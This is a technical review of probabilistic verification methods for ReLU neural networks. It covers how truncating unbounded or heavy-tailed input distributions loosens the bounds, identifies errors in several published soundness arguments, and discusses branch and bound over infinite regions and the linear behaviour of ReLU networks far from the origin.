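Li and colleagues state that the algorithm returns an interval narrower than the user's threshold ε, because it stops once the undecided boxes together hold less than ε of the probability. This omits δ, and the correct limit on the width is ε + δ. The interval is still valid, and an easy way to keep its width below ε is to choose a start region with δ below ε/2 and refine until the undecided boxes hold less than ε/2.

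When failures are rare, the probability left outside the box can be large relative to the violation probability. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the start region for f and the normal input is [−4.42, 4.42]. Even perfect refinement can only bound the violation probability between 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The exact value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

In the experiments, δ is too small to matter. Li and colleagues tested nine networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Their tree method gave intervals 0.015 to 0.076 wide. ProbStar, a tool for ReLU networks that carries sets of inputs symbolically through the layers, gave intervals 0.046 to 0.120 wide. The tree method's intervals were narrower because of their lower bounds; ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks. In parallel runs, the tree method took 47 to 386 seconds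 and ProbStar took 145 to 747, but the tree method used a graphics processor and ProbStar could not use one.

All the methods skipped boxes with a probability below 10⁻⁵. A width of 0.015 therefore means that over 1,500 such boxes remained undecided. The region outside the start region adds no more to the width than one such box.

The rocket lander, with nine inputs, was harder. Over four combinations of network and property, the interval widths were 0.65, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.08, compared with 0.72, 0.83, 0.55 and 0.36 for ProbStar. An interval of width 0.65 provides very little information about safety.

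Li and colleagues also varied the parts of their method separately. On the rocket lander, the average width stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 across different mixtures of Gaussian and uniform samples. Their rule for choosing cuts, which uses differences in the output and also controls the shape of the boxes, reduced the average width from 0.919 to 0.247. They tuned the ACAS Xu settings on one of the nine test networks, and that network gave the narrowest interval, so its result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

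### Linear bounds used outside their box

The idea of turning linear bounds into probability bounds goes back to Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*. They compute a linear function A·x + d that lies below a classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, on a ball around the image. If the random input X always stays in this ball, then

P(margin > 0) ≥ P(A·X + d > 0).

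The right side is easy to compute for Gaussian noise, because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. But Gaussian noise can fall outside a ball of any radius, so Weng and colleagues replace the inequality with "≈" and require the ball to hold 99.7% of the probability. They base this figure on the rule that a normal variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time.

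Gaussian noise on one coordinate stays within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the probability that independent noise stays within this range on all of them is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or 12%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.02%.

Their results for bounded noise do not have this problem. For a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, lowering the guarantee from 100% to 99.99% increased the certified noise radius by 76%, from 0.0316 to 0.0556. On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 11%.

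BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's verifier, adds branch and bound to this idea. It splits on neuron states instead of input boxes, so a branch is a list of conditions such as "neuron 5 is on and neuron 8 is off". Fixing a neuron's state makes its ReLU linear and removes its relaxation error. For each branch, linear bound propagation gives lower and upper functions for the output and for the neurons in the list. BaB-prob uses these functions to bound the probability that the conditions and the requirement both hold. It then sums the bounds over all branches and splits the branch with the largest gap between its upper and lower bounds. The process ends because a network has finitely many neurons.

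The linear functions are valid only on a bounded set D. Wang and Tsiotras assume that X lies in D and, if it does not, tell the user to take D as a (1 − δ)-confidence set. A lemma in their appendix compares sets of points inside D, but the next proof uses it to compare probabilities over the whole space, which is correct only if D holds all the probability. Neither this proof nor the formula for the global bounds adds δ back to account for the probability outside D.

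Network f is a counterexample. For D = [−3, 3], the lower function is 2 − x/3, which is positive for x < 6, while f is positive only for x < 4. Before any splitting, the formula therefore gives P(X < 6) as a lower bound on the probability that the requirement holds, but the true probability is P(X < 4), which is smaller.

| Input | Claimed upper bound on the violation probability | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
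| Standard normal | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Scaled t | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Standard Cauchy | 0.053 | 0.078 |

All three claimed bounds are false. When asked whether f meets its requirement with probability at least 0.99999 under the normal input, BaB-prob incorrectly returns yes. Splitting on the neuron would give the exact probability here, but the algorithm stops before splitting because the false bound is enough for it to return an answer. Splitting cannot remove some other errors. For instance, the neuron ReLU(x − 4) is off throughout [−3, 3], so the verifier replaces it with 0 everywhere and never splits on it.

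The repair is to count only points in D and then add δ to the upper end:

Σ P(lower event and X in D) ≤ P(f(X) > 0) ≤ Σ P(upper event and X in D) + δ.

Each sum runs over the branches. The lower event is the set of inputs for which the linear functions guarantee the branch's conditions and a positive output, and the upper event is the set for which they leave both possible. Subtracting δ from the original lower bound would not always give a valid bound, because outside D a lower function can lie above the matching upper function. Several branches may then count the same input, so with M branches the error can be as large as Mδ.

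The experiments estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the repair would take one extra test per sample. Sampling also means that the reported answers are only probably sound. Wang and Tsiotras draw 100,000 samples for each probability and report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. These percentages are approximate because the confidence formula requires the true branch probabilities, and they use estimates instead.

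The missing δ probably had little effect on their results. They ask whether the requirement holds with probability at least 0.95, using sets that contain 99.7% of the Gaussian's probability. To prove this for the original input, they would need a conditional probability of at least 0.95/0.997, or about 0.953. In their soundness check, BaB-prob agreed with a sampled reference on all 60 toy problems, but only a network with a probability very close to 0.95 could have exposed the error.

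The main experiments measured how many problems each method settled within 120 seconds. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons in layer order. The other also uses BaBSR, a score from worst-case verification that estimates how much a split will improve the bound. The input-splitting method comes from Boetius and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, BaBSR |
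|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

Input splitting works much better with five inputs, and neuron splitting works much better with 30 or more. Li and colleagues found that input splitting failed on every ACAS Xu network even after two hours, but their task differed from the one behind the 92% here. Deciding whether a probability exceeds 0.95 can take only a few large boxes, while Li and colleagues kept refining until every undecided box held only a tiny probability.

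The noise in the image experiments was also very weak. On MNIST, the ball containing 99.7% of the noise's probability had a radius of 0.02. If the ball is Euclidean, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel, which is about a sixth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### How wide the box has to be

An input point with n coordinates falls outside the box if any coordinate falls outside its interval. To keep the total probability outside the box at δ, each coordinate can have a probability of about δ/n of falling outside its interval. Allocating δ/n to each is also safe when the coordinates are dependent, because the probability that at least one falls outside is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

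For small δ/n, the required half-width B is slightly less than √(2 ln(n/δ)) for the standard normal, about (0.42n/δ)^(1/3) for the scaled t, and about 0.64n/δ for the Cauchy.

| Independent inputs and remainder | Standard normal | Scaled t | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, δ = 0.003 | 2.97 | 5.13 | 212 |
| 1 input, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 4.42 | 34.9 | 63,700 |
| 100 inputs, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 5.33 | 162 | 6.4 million |
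| 100 inputs, δ = 10⁻⁹ | 6.81 | 3,490 | 64 billion |

With 100 inputs, reducing the probability outside the box from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ makes the box 28% wider if the inputs are normal and 10,000 times wider if they are Cauchy.

The width of the box affects every unstable neuron. On a pre-activation range [−B, B], the upper line for the ReLU has its largest error, B/2, at z = 0. With 100 inputs and δ = 10⁻⁵, the largest error for a neuron that takes a single input is 2.7 under the normal, 81 under the scaled t and 3.2 million under the Cauchy. These errors occur at the origin, and most of the inputs are near it.

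Halving the box repeatedly reduces this error quickly in one dimension. It takes 4 halvings for the normal, 9 for the scaled t and 24 for the Cauchy to reach a piece of length 1 or less near the origin. But with 100 inputs, the verifier has to halve along each of them, so reaching a single small box near the origin takes 400, 900 or 2,400 cuts. Each cut also creates another box for the verifier to check.

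Heavy tails would cause two further problems for the tree method. First, the half of its samples that are drawn uniformly would be almost useless. In the Cauchy box with half-width 6.4 million, 94% of the probability is within 10 of the origin, but a uniform sample lands there only about once in 600,000 draws. Second, the method rotates a correlated Gaussian to make its coordinates independent, so that the probability of a box is a simple product. Rotation generally doesn't make the coordinates of other distributions independent. In a multivariate t distribution, for example, uncorrelated coordinates are still dependent.

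Splitting on neuron states depends less on the width of the box. Network f needs one split for an exact answer, whether the half-width is 5 or 6.4 million. For any ReLU network, the number of branches is at most the number of possible on/off patterns. Heavy tails can still make the early bounds loose, so the verifier may have to check more of these patterns before it reaches an answer.

### Gaussian weights in Bayesian networks

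Truncation is hardest to justify when the random quantities are the weights of a Bayesian neural network, because there are so many of them. Truncating each of 10,000 independent Gaussian weights at three standard deviations leaves a box with probability 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁻¹². The correction (1 − δ)p ≤ P ≤ (1 − δ)p + δ gives an interval from almost 0 to almost 1, whatever the verifier proved about the truncated network. The MNIST percentages of Berrada and colleagues come from networks truncated in this way, so they imply practically nothing about the original networks.

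With 10,000 weights, cutting each one at 4.9 standard deviations instead of 3 gives a somewhat wider box that holds 99% of the probability. Proving anything about every network in that box is then difficult.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid truncation by leaving weights undecided. Their inputs are not random. They take a bounded set of inputs and ask for the probability that a network drawn from the weight distribution gives an acceptable output on the entire set. The algorithm draws a weight vector, builds a box around it and propagates the input set and the weight box together. Because a weight and an activation can both vary, the range of their product comes from the four products of their end points. If every output is acceptable, the algorithm keeps the weight box. The probabilities of disjoint safe boxes then add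 up to a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ Σᵢ Πⱼ P(weight j lies in its interval in box i).

Weights outside all the boxes count as unsafe, so the bound is valid for the full Gaussian distribution. If the distribution is not Gaussian or the weights are correlated, Wicker and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

The margin around each sampled weight vector is the critical setting, because a wider box holds more probability but is more likely to fail the safety check. Using many narrow boxes instead is impractical. With 10,000 weights, it would take about 5 × 10¹¹ disjoint boxes, each extending three standard deviations to each side, to reach a total probability of 0.9.

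The algorithm also merges overlapping boxes before it adds their probabilities. If merging means taking the smallest box around two others, that box can contain weights the algorithm hasn't checked, so the bound could be false. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a follow-up, handles overlaps with the Bonferroni inequality, which subtracts the probability of each pairwise overlap from the sum and needs no merging.

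Wicker and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on four properties. Interval propagation gave lower bounds on the probability of safety of 0.970 to 0.9999 and took 26 to 136 seconds. Linear bound propagation raised the lowest of these to 0.980 but took about five times as long.

On MNIST, they allowed changes of up to 0.001 per pixel for networks with two hidden layers. With 256 neurons per layer, more than half of 100 test images had a certified probability of safety above 0.9. A network this size has about 269,000 weights and biases. To hold 90% of the probability, a single box centred on their means must extend 5.1 standard deviations to each side, and a box that wide can pass the check only if the standard deviations are small.

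## Branch and bound over infinite regions

A verifier that truncates the input can never make its interval narrower than δ. Branch and bound avoids this limit if it starts from the whole input space and lets some branches extend to infinity. The verifier can then try to prove something about an infinite branch and split it again if that fails.

Boetius and colleagues take this approach in an algorithm called PV (ProbabilisticVerification). In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, they assumed a bounded input box, on the grounds that bounded inputs are common in machine learning. The January 2025 version drops this assumption and adds a rule for splitting infinite sides. The paper then appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025).

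### The predecessor, FairSquare

PV builds on FairSquare, a tool that *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) introduced to check small decision-making programs for fairness. FairSquare bounds a ratio of two conditional probabilities, such as the one in demographic parity, by rewriting it in terms of four joint probabilities. One of these is the probability that a person belongs to the minority, is qualified and receives a "yes".

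FairSquare computes only lower bounds. It gets an upper bound on each probability from a lower bound on the probability of the opposite event, so it tracks eight quantities. In each round, it finds a new box for each quantity using Z3, an SMT solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetic constraints). It then adds the probability of each box to the matching lower bound and checks whether the ratio is now certain to lie on one side of the threshold.

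FairSquare produces a proof rather than a statistical estimate. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents a sampling tool called VeriFair, describes FairSquare's guarantee as stronger in theory than VeriFair's because FairSquare "never responds incorrectly". However, FairSquare relies on SMT solving, which takes a lot of computation. PV also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes by splitting and bound propagation.

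### How PV works

Let p be the probability that the network's output is at least 0. PV keeps a list of undecided branches, each of which is a box whose sides may be infinite. At first the list contains only the whole input space, and the bounds on p are 0 and 1. PV then repeats four steps:

1. Select the branch with the most probability, or several such branches if the hardware can process them in parallel.
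2. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over the branch.
3. If the lower limit is at least 0, remove the branch and add its probability to the lower bound on p. If the upper limit is below 0, remove the branch and subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, split the branch in two along one of the inputs and put both halves on the list.

The gap between the two bounds always equals the total probability of the undecided branches. A user can stop PV at any time and still have a valid interval.

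If a requirement combines several probabilities, PV runs one copy of this loop for each and evaluates the formula on the resulting intervals. Suppose the probability of a "yes" lies between 0.40 and 0.42 for the disadvantaged group and between 0.45 and 0.46 for the advantaged group. The ratio then lies between 0.87 and 0.93, which proves demographic parity at a threshold of 0.8.

PV splits a finite side at its midpoint. An infinite side has no midpoint, so Boetius and colleagues use a different rule:

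- A side that is infinite in both directions is split at 0.
- A side [a, ∞) is split at 2a or at 1, whichever is larger.
- A side (−∞, b] is split at 2b or at −1, whichever is smaller.

Starting from the real line, the cuts on the right therefore fall at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The remaining infinite interval loses probability at a rate that depends on the distribution's tail. Far from the origin, each doubling of the cut point divides the interval's probability by 2 for the Cauchy and by 8 for the scaled t. For the normal, moving the cut from 4 to 8 divides it by 5 × 10¹⁰.

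The rule depends on the units of the input, because 0 and 1 are fixed points. If an input has mean one million and standard deviation 1, PV makes about 20 nearly useless cuts before it reaches the relevant region. It then needs 19 halvings to produce branches of length 1. Rescaling the input first avoids this.

### Computing the probability of a box

Step 3 requires computing the probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of F(b) − F(a) over the box's sides [a, b], where F(x) = P(X ≤ x). The formula also works for infinite sides, because F(∞) = 1 and F(−∞) = 0. PV can handle the Cauchy and the scaled t because each has a formula for F. It can also handle mixtures of such distributions, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of conditional ones.

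A correlated Gaussian vector Z has no closed formula for the probability of a box. Boetius and colleagues get around this with a linear change of variables. If Z has mean μ and covariance Σ = AAᵀ, then

Z = AX + μ,

where X is a vector of independent standard normal variables. PV adds this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer and splits the space of X instead.

The same technique works for any linear mixture of independent variables, including Cauchy variables. It does not cover the multivariate t distribution, in which one random scale divides every component of a Gaussian vector.

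The extra layer can make infinite branches harder to decide. If a neuron receives X₁ − X₂ and both variables lie in [1, ∞), its pre-activation ranges over the whole real line, where ReLU has no linear upper bound. CROWN, which PV uses in the experiments, cannot give a finite limit for this neuron, so PV must keep splitting until the branch holds very little probability.

### Running PV on f and g

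Interval arithmetic is enough for network f. The output is 3 on (−∞, 0], so PV decides that entire region in one step. The cuts at 1, 2 and 4 then produce three finite branches that all meet the requirement.

On the remaining branch, [4, ∞), the output is at most 0. PV counts a branch as a violation only if the output's upper bound is strictly below 0, so it splits this branch again. On [8, ∞), the output is at most −4, so PV counts that branch as a violation.

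Only [4, 8] is left, and PV repeatedly halves it around the boundary at 4. Reducing the gap to 10⁻⁶ takes 10 halvings for the normal, 14 for the scaled t and 17 for the Cauchy. Neither tail contributes to the gap, and these numbers differ because the distributions have different densities near 4.

Network g is harder for interval arithmetic. The left half is again easy, since the output on (−∞, 0] is −0.5. On a right-hand branch [a, ∞) with a ≥ 1, ReLU(x) lies in [a, ∞) and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [a − 1, ∞). Their difference is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Subtracting one unbounded interval from the other gives the whole real line, however large a is.

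Interval arithmetic does only a little better on finite branches. On [a, a + w] with a ≥ 1, it bounds the output of g by [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w], so it can decide the branch only if w is at most 0.5. PV therefore has to cover the tail with branches no longer than 0.5 until the remaining probability is small enough.

CROWN tracks how both neurons depend on x. When both are active, it subtracts x − 1 from x before substituting any numbers, and the result is exactly 0.5. It can therefore decide every finite branch that the doubling rule produces beyond 1 without splitting it further. The table shows how many branches beyond 1 each method needs before the right tail has probability at most 10⁻⁶.

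| Input | Point beyond which the probability is 10⁻⁶ | Branches with intervals | Branches with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.75 | 8 | 3 |
| Scaled t | 59.6 | 118 | 6 |
| Standard Cauchy | 318,000 | 637,000 | 19 |

For the Cauchy, the count with interval bounds is inversely proportional to the probability left over, while the count with linear bounds grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. Isolating the boundary at x = 0.5 to the same precision takes 18 halvings, so with linear bounds the Cauchy tail takes about as much work as the boundary.

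After settling (−∞, 0], [0, 0.25], [0.5, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 4] in its first few branches, PV bounds the violation probability of g under the Cauchy input between 0.578 and 0.726. The exact value is 0.648.

The difference between the distributions grows with the number of inputs. With five independent inputs and a total remainder of 10⁻⁶, the doubling rule divides each input's range into 8 finite pieces for the normal and 46 for the Cauchy. A full grid would have about 33,000 boxes for the normal and 206 million for the Cauchy. PV can avoid building the whole grid by settling large boxes early and leaving improbable corners undecided, but the grid's size indicates how many boxes a difficult network could require.

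### Infinity in floating-point arithmetic

In principle, CROWN could decide g on all of [1, ∞) with a single branch, under any distribution, because its lower and upper functions there are both 0·x + 0.5. To turn these functions into numerical bounds, however, a program multiplies the coefficient 0 by the endpoint ∞. This product is undefined, and standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number").

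The problem is not special to g. The usual formula for the lower limit of w·x on [l, u] is

max(w, 0)·l + min(w, 0)·u.

One of the two factors is always zero, so for w = 1 on [8, ∞), a literal implementation computes 1·8 + 0·∞ and gets NaN instead of 8. The upper line for an unstable ReLU has a similar problem, because its slope u/(u − l) becomes ∞/∞.

Both cases have a safe replacement. The product 0·x is 0 for every real x, so a program can set 0 × ∞ to 0. If only u is infinite, the program can use the limiting slope of 1. Boetius and colleagues state their interval and CROWN formulas for finite endpoints and do not specify how their code handles infinite ones.

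PV can remain sound even without a convention. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a program that tests the two conditions in step 3 as written leaves the branch undecided and splits it, which takes extra time but keeps PV sound. However, a program that instead tests whether a branch is undecided, and removes it if the test is false, could discard a branch about which it has proved nothing.

Another option is to replace ∞ with a very large number M, which amounts to truncation with remainder mass P(X > M).

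Rounding can also change the network's output. In 32-bit arithmetic, x − 1 rounds to x once x exceeds about 34 million, so a computer would evaluate g as −0.5 there, although the exact value is 0.5. The Cauchy input exceeds this point with probability 9.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a probability proved for the exact network could be off by that amount for the running program. For the normal input, the effect is far too small to matter.

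### Soundness and completeness

PV is sound if the output bounds are valid and the box probabilities are correct. In that case, the inputs in each branch it removes either all meet the requirement or all violate it. The branches overlap only at their edges, which have probability zero if the input distribution has a density. The argument holds regardless of the distribution's tails.

Completeness requires more. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV eventually gives an answer if four conditions hold:

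- As a branch shrinks to a point, the lower and upper limits on the output converge to the same value.
- PV eventually selects every undecided branch that has positive probability.
- PV keeps splitting along every input, not just some of them.
- The true answer does not lie exactly on the threshold, and the output is exactly 0 with probability zero.

CROWN satisfies the first condition for ReLU networks, although a smaller branch can temporarily have a worse limit. For one ReLU neuron on [−3, 2], CROWN's lower limit is 0. On the smaller interval [−1, 2], CROWN uses a different lower line, and the limit drops to −1. The bounds on p still never get worse, because PV keeps the branches it has already settled.

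The last condition rules out networks whose output is exactly 0 over a whole region. Lowering g by another 0.5 would make its output 0 for every x ≥ 1. These inputs meet the requirement, but interval arithmetic can never prove that they do, because it returns [−w, w] on a piece of length w. Under the normal input distribution, these inputs have probability 0.159, which would never be decided.

Boetius and colleagues call the condition mild because the user can require an output of at least some small ε instead of 0. In this example, that change would turn the entire flat region into a violation and raise the violation probability from 0.841 to 1. CROWN works better here because it computes the output as exactly 0, which shows that the region satisfies the original requirement.

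Infinite branches add a step to the proof that the probability bounds converge. On a bounded input space, repeated splitting shrinks every undecided branch towards a point, and the limits on the output become tight. On the real line, the leftover branch [2ᵏ, ∞) is infinitely long for every k. The paper claims in its proof that the side lengths of all undecided branches tend to zero, which is false for these leftovers.

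The result is still correct because the probability of the leftover regions tends to zero, which the paper proves in an earlier proposition about the selection of branches. For example, the sets [1, ∞), [2, ∞), [4, ∞) and so on are nested, and no number belongs to all of them, so their probability tends to zero under any probability distribution.

To complete the proof, suppose the user wants a gap below ε. PV splits until the infinite branches have a total probability below ε/2. The remaining branches are finite, so the usual argument applies, and PV refines them until the undecided ones also have a total probability below ε/2. The proof does not use a mean or a variance, so it also covers the Cauchy input.

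It does not guarantee a rate of convergence, however. For an input whose logarithm is standard Cauchy, the tail probability beyond x falls only like 1/(π ln x), so reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 459,000 doublings of x. A 64-bit floating-point number overflows after 1,024 doublings, when the tail probability is still 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. If PV cannot settle an infinite branch for the network, the gap will never fall below that value in practice.

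Always splitting the input with the longest side satisfies the third condition, because an infinite side is always the longest. In the main experiments, Boetius and colleagues instead use a rule called BaBSB, which the completeness theorem does not cover. BaBSB tries splitting each input, estimates the resulting limits with quick interval arithmetic, and picks the split with the best estimate.

On an infinite branch, interval arithmetic may return infinite bounds for every possible split, so BaBSB cannot rank them. PV breaks ties at random, which reduces the risk of repeatedly splitting the same input. A hybrid that splits along the longest side at every k-th split restores the completeness guarantee.

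### What the experiments tested

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on an Intel desktop processor from 2013, without a graphics processor. Only one of their three benchmarks has unbounded inputs, and none has heavy-tailed inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Distribution | Unbounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | 2 or 3 numbers, plus sex | Independent normals, or Bayesian networks of similar variables | Yes, except for sex |
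| ACAS Xu | 5 | Uniform | No |
| MiniACSIncome | 1 to 8 | Bayesian network of discrete variables | No |

The FairSquare benchmark comes from the evaluation of the earlier tool. Its networks have one or two neurons and predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age, years of education and, in the largest network, capital gains. The benchmark combines three networks, three input distributions and two fairness rules into 18 problems. The second rule is demographic parity among people aged 18 or over, and both rules use a threshold of 0.85.

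PV solved all 18 problems, while FairSquare solved 14 within its 15-minute limit. On those 14, PV had a median time of 4 seconds and a maximum of 17, compared with 44 and 657 seconds for FairSquare. PV took between 4 and 56 seconds on the other four. These results are good evidence that infinite sides are manageable with up to three Gaussian-like inputs and very small networks.

The number of problems PV solved on the same benchmark depended on its bounding method and splitting rule. PV solved 14 problems with interval arithmetic in place of CROWN, and only 8 with CROWN and the longest-side rule. The hybrid rule, which splits the longest side at every tenth split, solved all 18 and took slightly longer than BaBSB.

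Normal distributions give positive probability to negative ages, so Boetius and colleagues also restricted the inputs to realistic ranges. They call these distributions clipped, but they use truncated normals, which are normal distributions conditioned on a box. The neural network with three inputs satisfied demographic parity under both unbounded Bayesian networks but violated it under both restricted ones, so its apparent fairness depended partly on inputs that no real person could have.

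Restricting the inputs usually made PV faster. The exception was one problem with the same network, where PV solved the unbounded version in 56 seconds but ran out of time after 15 minutes on the restricted one. Its bounds converged very slowly on the restricted version, which suggests that the restriction moved more of the probability to a region where the network's decision boundary is complicated.

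The ACAS Xu task was to bound the share of uniformly distributed inputs that violate a safety property. ProVe_SLR, an earlier tool, computes this share exactly. Its developers had run it on faster hardware with a graphics processor.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact share | ProVe_SLR's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
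| N₄,₉ | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

PV reaches a useful interval sooner, but an hour is not enough for a precise one. After an hour, the intervals for two harder properties were still 0% to 30% and 0% to 15%.

PV was compared with ε-ProVe on 36 networks. PV's upper bounds hold with certainty, while ε-ProVe's hold with 99.9% confidence. Within a minute, PV had a tighter upper bound on 16 of the networks, and ε-ProVe did better on the other 20. On four of those 20, ε-ProVe reported 0.00% after a second, while PV's upper bounds after a minute were between 0.54% and 1.37%.

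In a second ACAS Xu test, Boetius and colleagues varied two of the five inputs around 25 reference points and bounded the probability of each of the five outputs. PV took 21 seconds on average to reach an interval 0.1 percentage points wide. SpaceScanner, a verifier that divides the input space into polytopes, took 33 minutes on average in a similar test. The two tests used different reference points, so the comparison is approximate.

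MiniACSIncome uses US census data to test whether networks satisfy demographic parity between the sexes. PV took 22 minutes with seven variables and 31 million possible combinations, but did not finish within an hour with eight variables and 2.4 billion combinations. On a four-variable version, verifying networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as verifying small ones. However, the larger networks predicted income no better, so their decision boundaries may not have been more complicated.

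The number of inputs therefore limits PV more than the number of neurons does. Boetius and colleagues suggest splitting on neuron states, which for g would give three regions under any input distribution. In several dimensions, such regions are no longer boxes, and their probabilities take a lot of computation, which is why Wang and Tsiotras's neuron splitting relies on sampling.

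## What a ReLU network does far from the origin

Truncation leaves the tail undecided, and branch and bound may have to split it many times. Both can save work by using the fact that, along any ray from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes an affine function of the distance. The same network with all its biases removed gives the slope of that function, which is often enough to decide whether the requirement holds for all large inputs in a given direction.

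### Linear regions and rays

A linear region is a set of inputs on which every neuron stays on or stays off, so the network is affine there. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns and therefore finitely many linear regions. Each region is a polyhedron, because each neuron's state adds one linear inequality on x. Finitely many bounded sets cannot cover the input space, so some regions are unbounded.

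*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that every ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change region only finitely often.

The last change along a ray can happen arbitrarily far out, depending on the ray's direction. With two inputs, for example, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − 1) switches on at t = 1/ε along the ray t·(1, ε). No finite box contains all the changes, even for a network this small. In practice, the output may become nearly linear much sooner. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that two-layer networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a linear function along rays outside the range of their training data.

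### High confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues used their result to explain why classifiers can be very confident about meaningless inputs. In the last region along a ray, each class's score is an affine function of the distance t. If one class has the steepest slope, its lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same slope vector in any region. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes the confidence approach 100% more slowly as t grows.

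To test this, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a factor α until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They compared standard training with their own method, ACET, which alters noise images to raise the classifier's confidence and penalizes that confidence during training.

| Training images | Median α, standard training | Median α, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
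| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET made a very large difference on MNIST but none on CIFAR-100. Most of the scaled images lie outside the valid pixel range, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values are bounded. Even after they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, the standard classifiers classified at least 98.7% of them with confidence above 95%.

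*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) constructs a classifier whose confidence provably falls far from the training data. For Bayesian ReLU networks with two classes and Gaussian weights, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that the confidence tends to a constant below 1.

The linear growth that makes a classifier overconfident also helps a verifier, because it makes the sign of the output predictable at large inputs.

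### The bias-free network

Let f₀ be the bias-free network, which has the same weights as f and every bias set to zero. Because ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z) for t ≥ 0, the whole bias-free network scales with its input:

f₀(tx) = t·f₀(x).

Its sign is therefore the same all along a ray.

The two networks never differ by more than a constant. Number the layers from 1, and let Cₖ be a limit on the difference between their values at layer k, before the ReLU. They receive the same input, so C₀ = 0. A ReLU cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by Wₖ increases it by a factor of at most ‖Wₖ‖, the most that Wₖ can stretch any vector, and the bias adds at most ‖bₖ‖. Hence

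Cₖ = ‖Wₖ‖Cₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖,

and the value C at the last layer satisfies |f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ C for every x.

Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021) use this recursion in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* to prove that a network needs no biases if the function it computes scales with its input. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026) give a version that also covers max pooling in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*.

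Neither paper applies the bound to violation probabilities, but the step is short. Take an input x with ‖x‖ ≥ r and let u = x/‖x‖ be its direction. Then f₀(x) = ‖x‖f₀(u), so

- if f₀(u) > C/r, then f(x) > 0 and the input meets the requirement;
- if f₀(u) < −C/r, then f(x) < 0 and the input violates it.

The test leaves only the directions in which f₀(u) lies within C/r of zero. It also bounds the violation probability in the tail under any input distribution:

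P(f₀(X) < −C, ‖X‖ > r) ≤ P(f(X) < 0, ‖X‖ > r) ≤ P(f₀(X) < C, ‖X‖ > r).

The constant C can be very large because it involves products of the layers' norms. For seven layers, each with weight norm 5 and bias norm 1, C is 19,531. A direction u with |f₀(u)| = 1 is then settled only beyond that radius. A standard normal input almost never falls that far out, so the test would add nothing to truncation, but a Cauchy input does with probability 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

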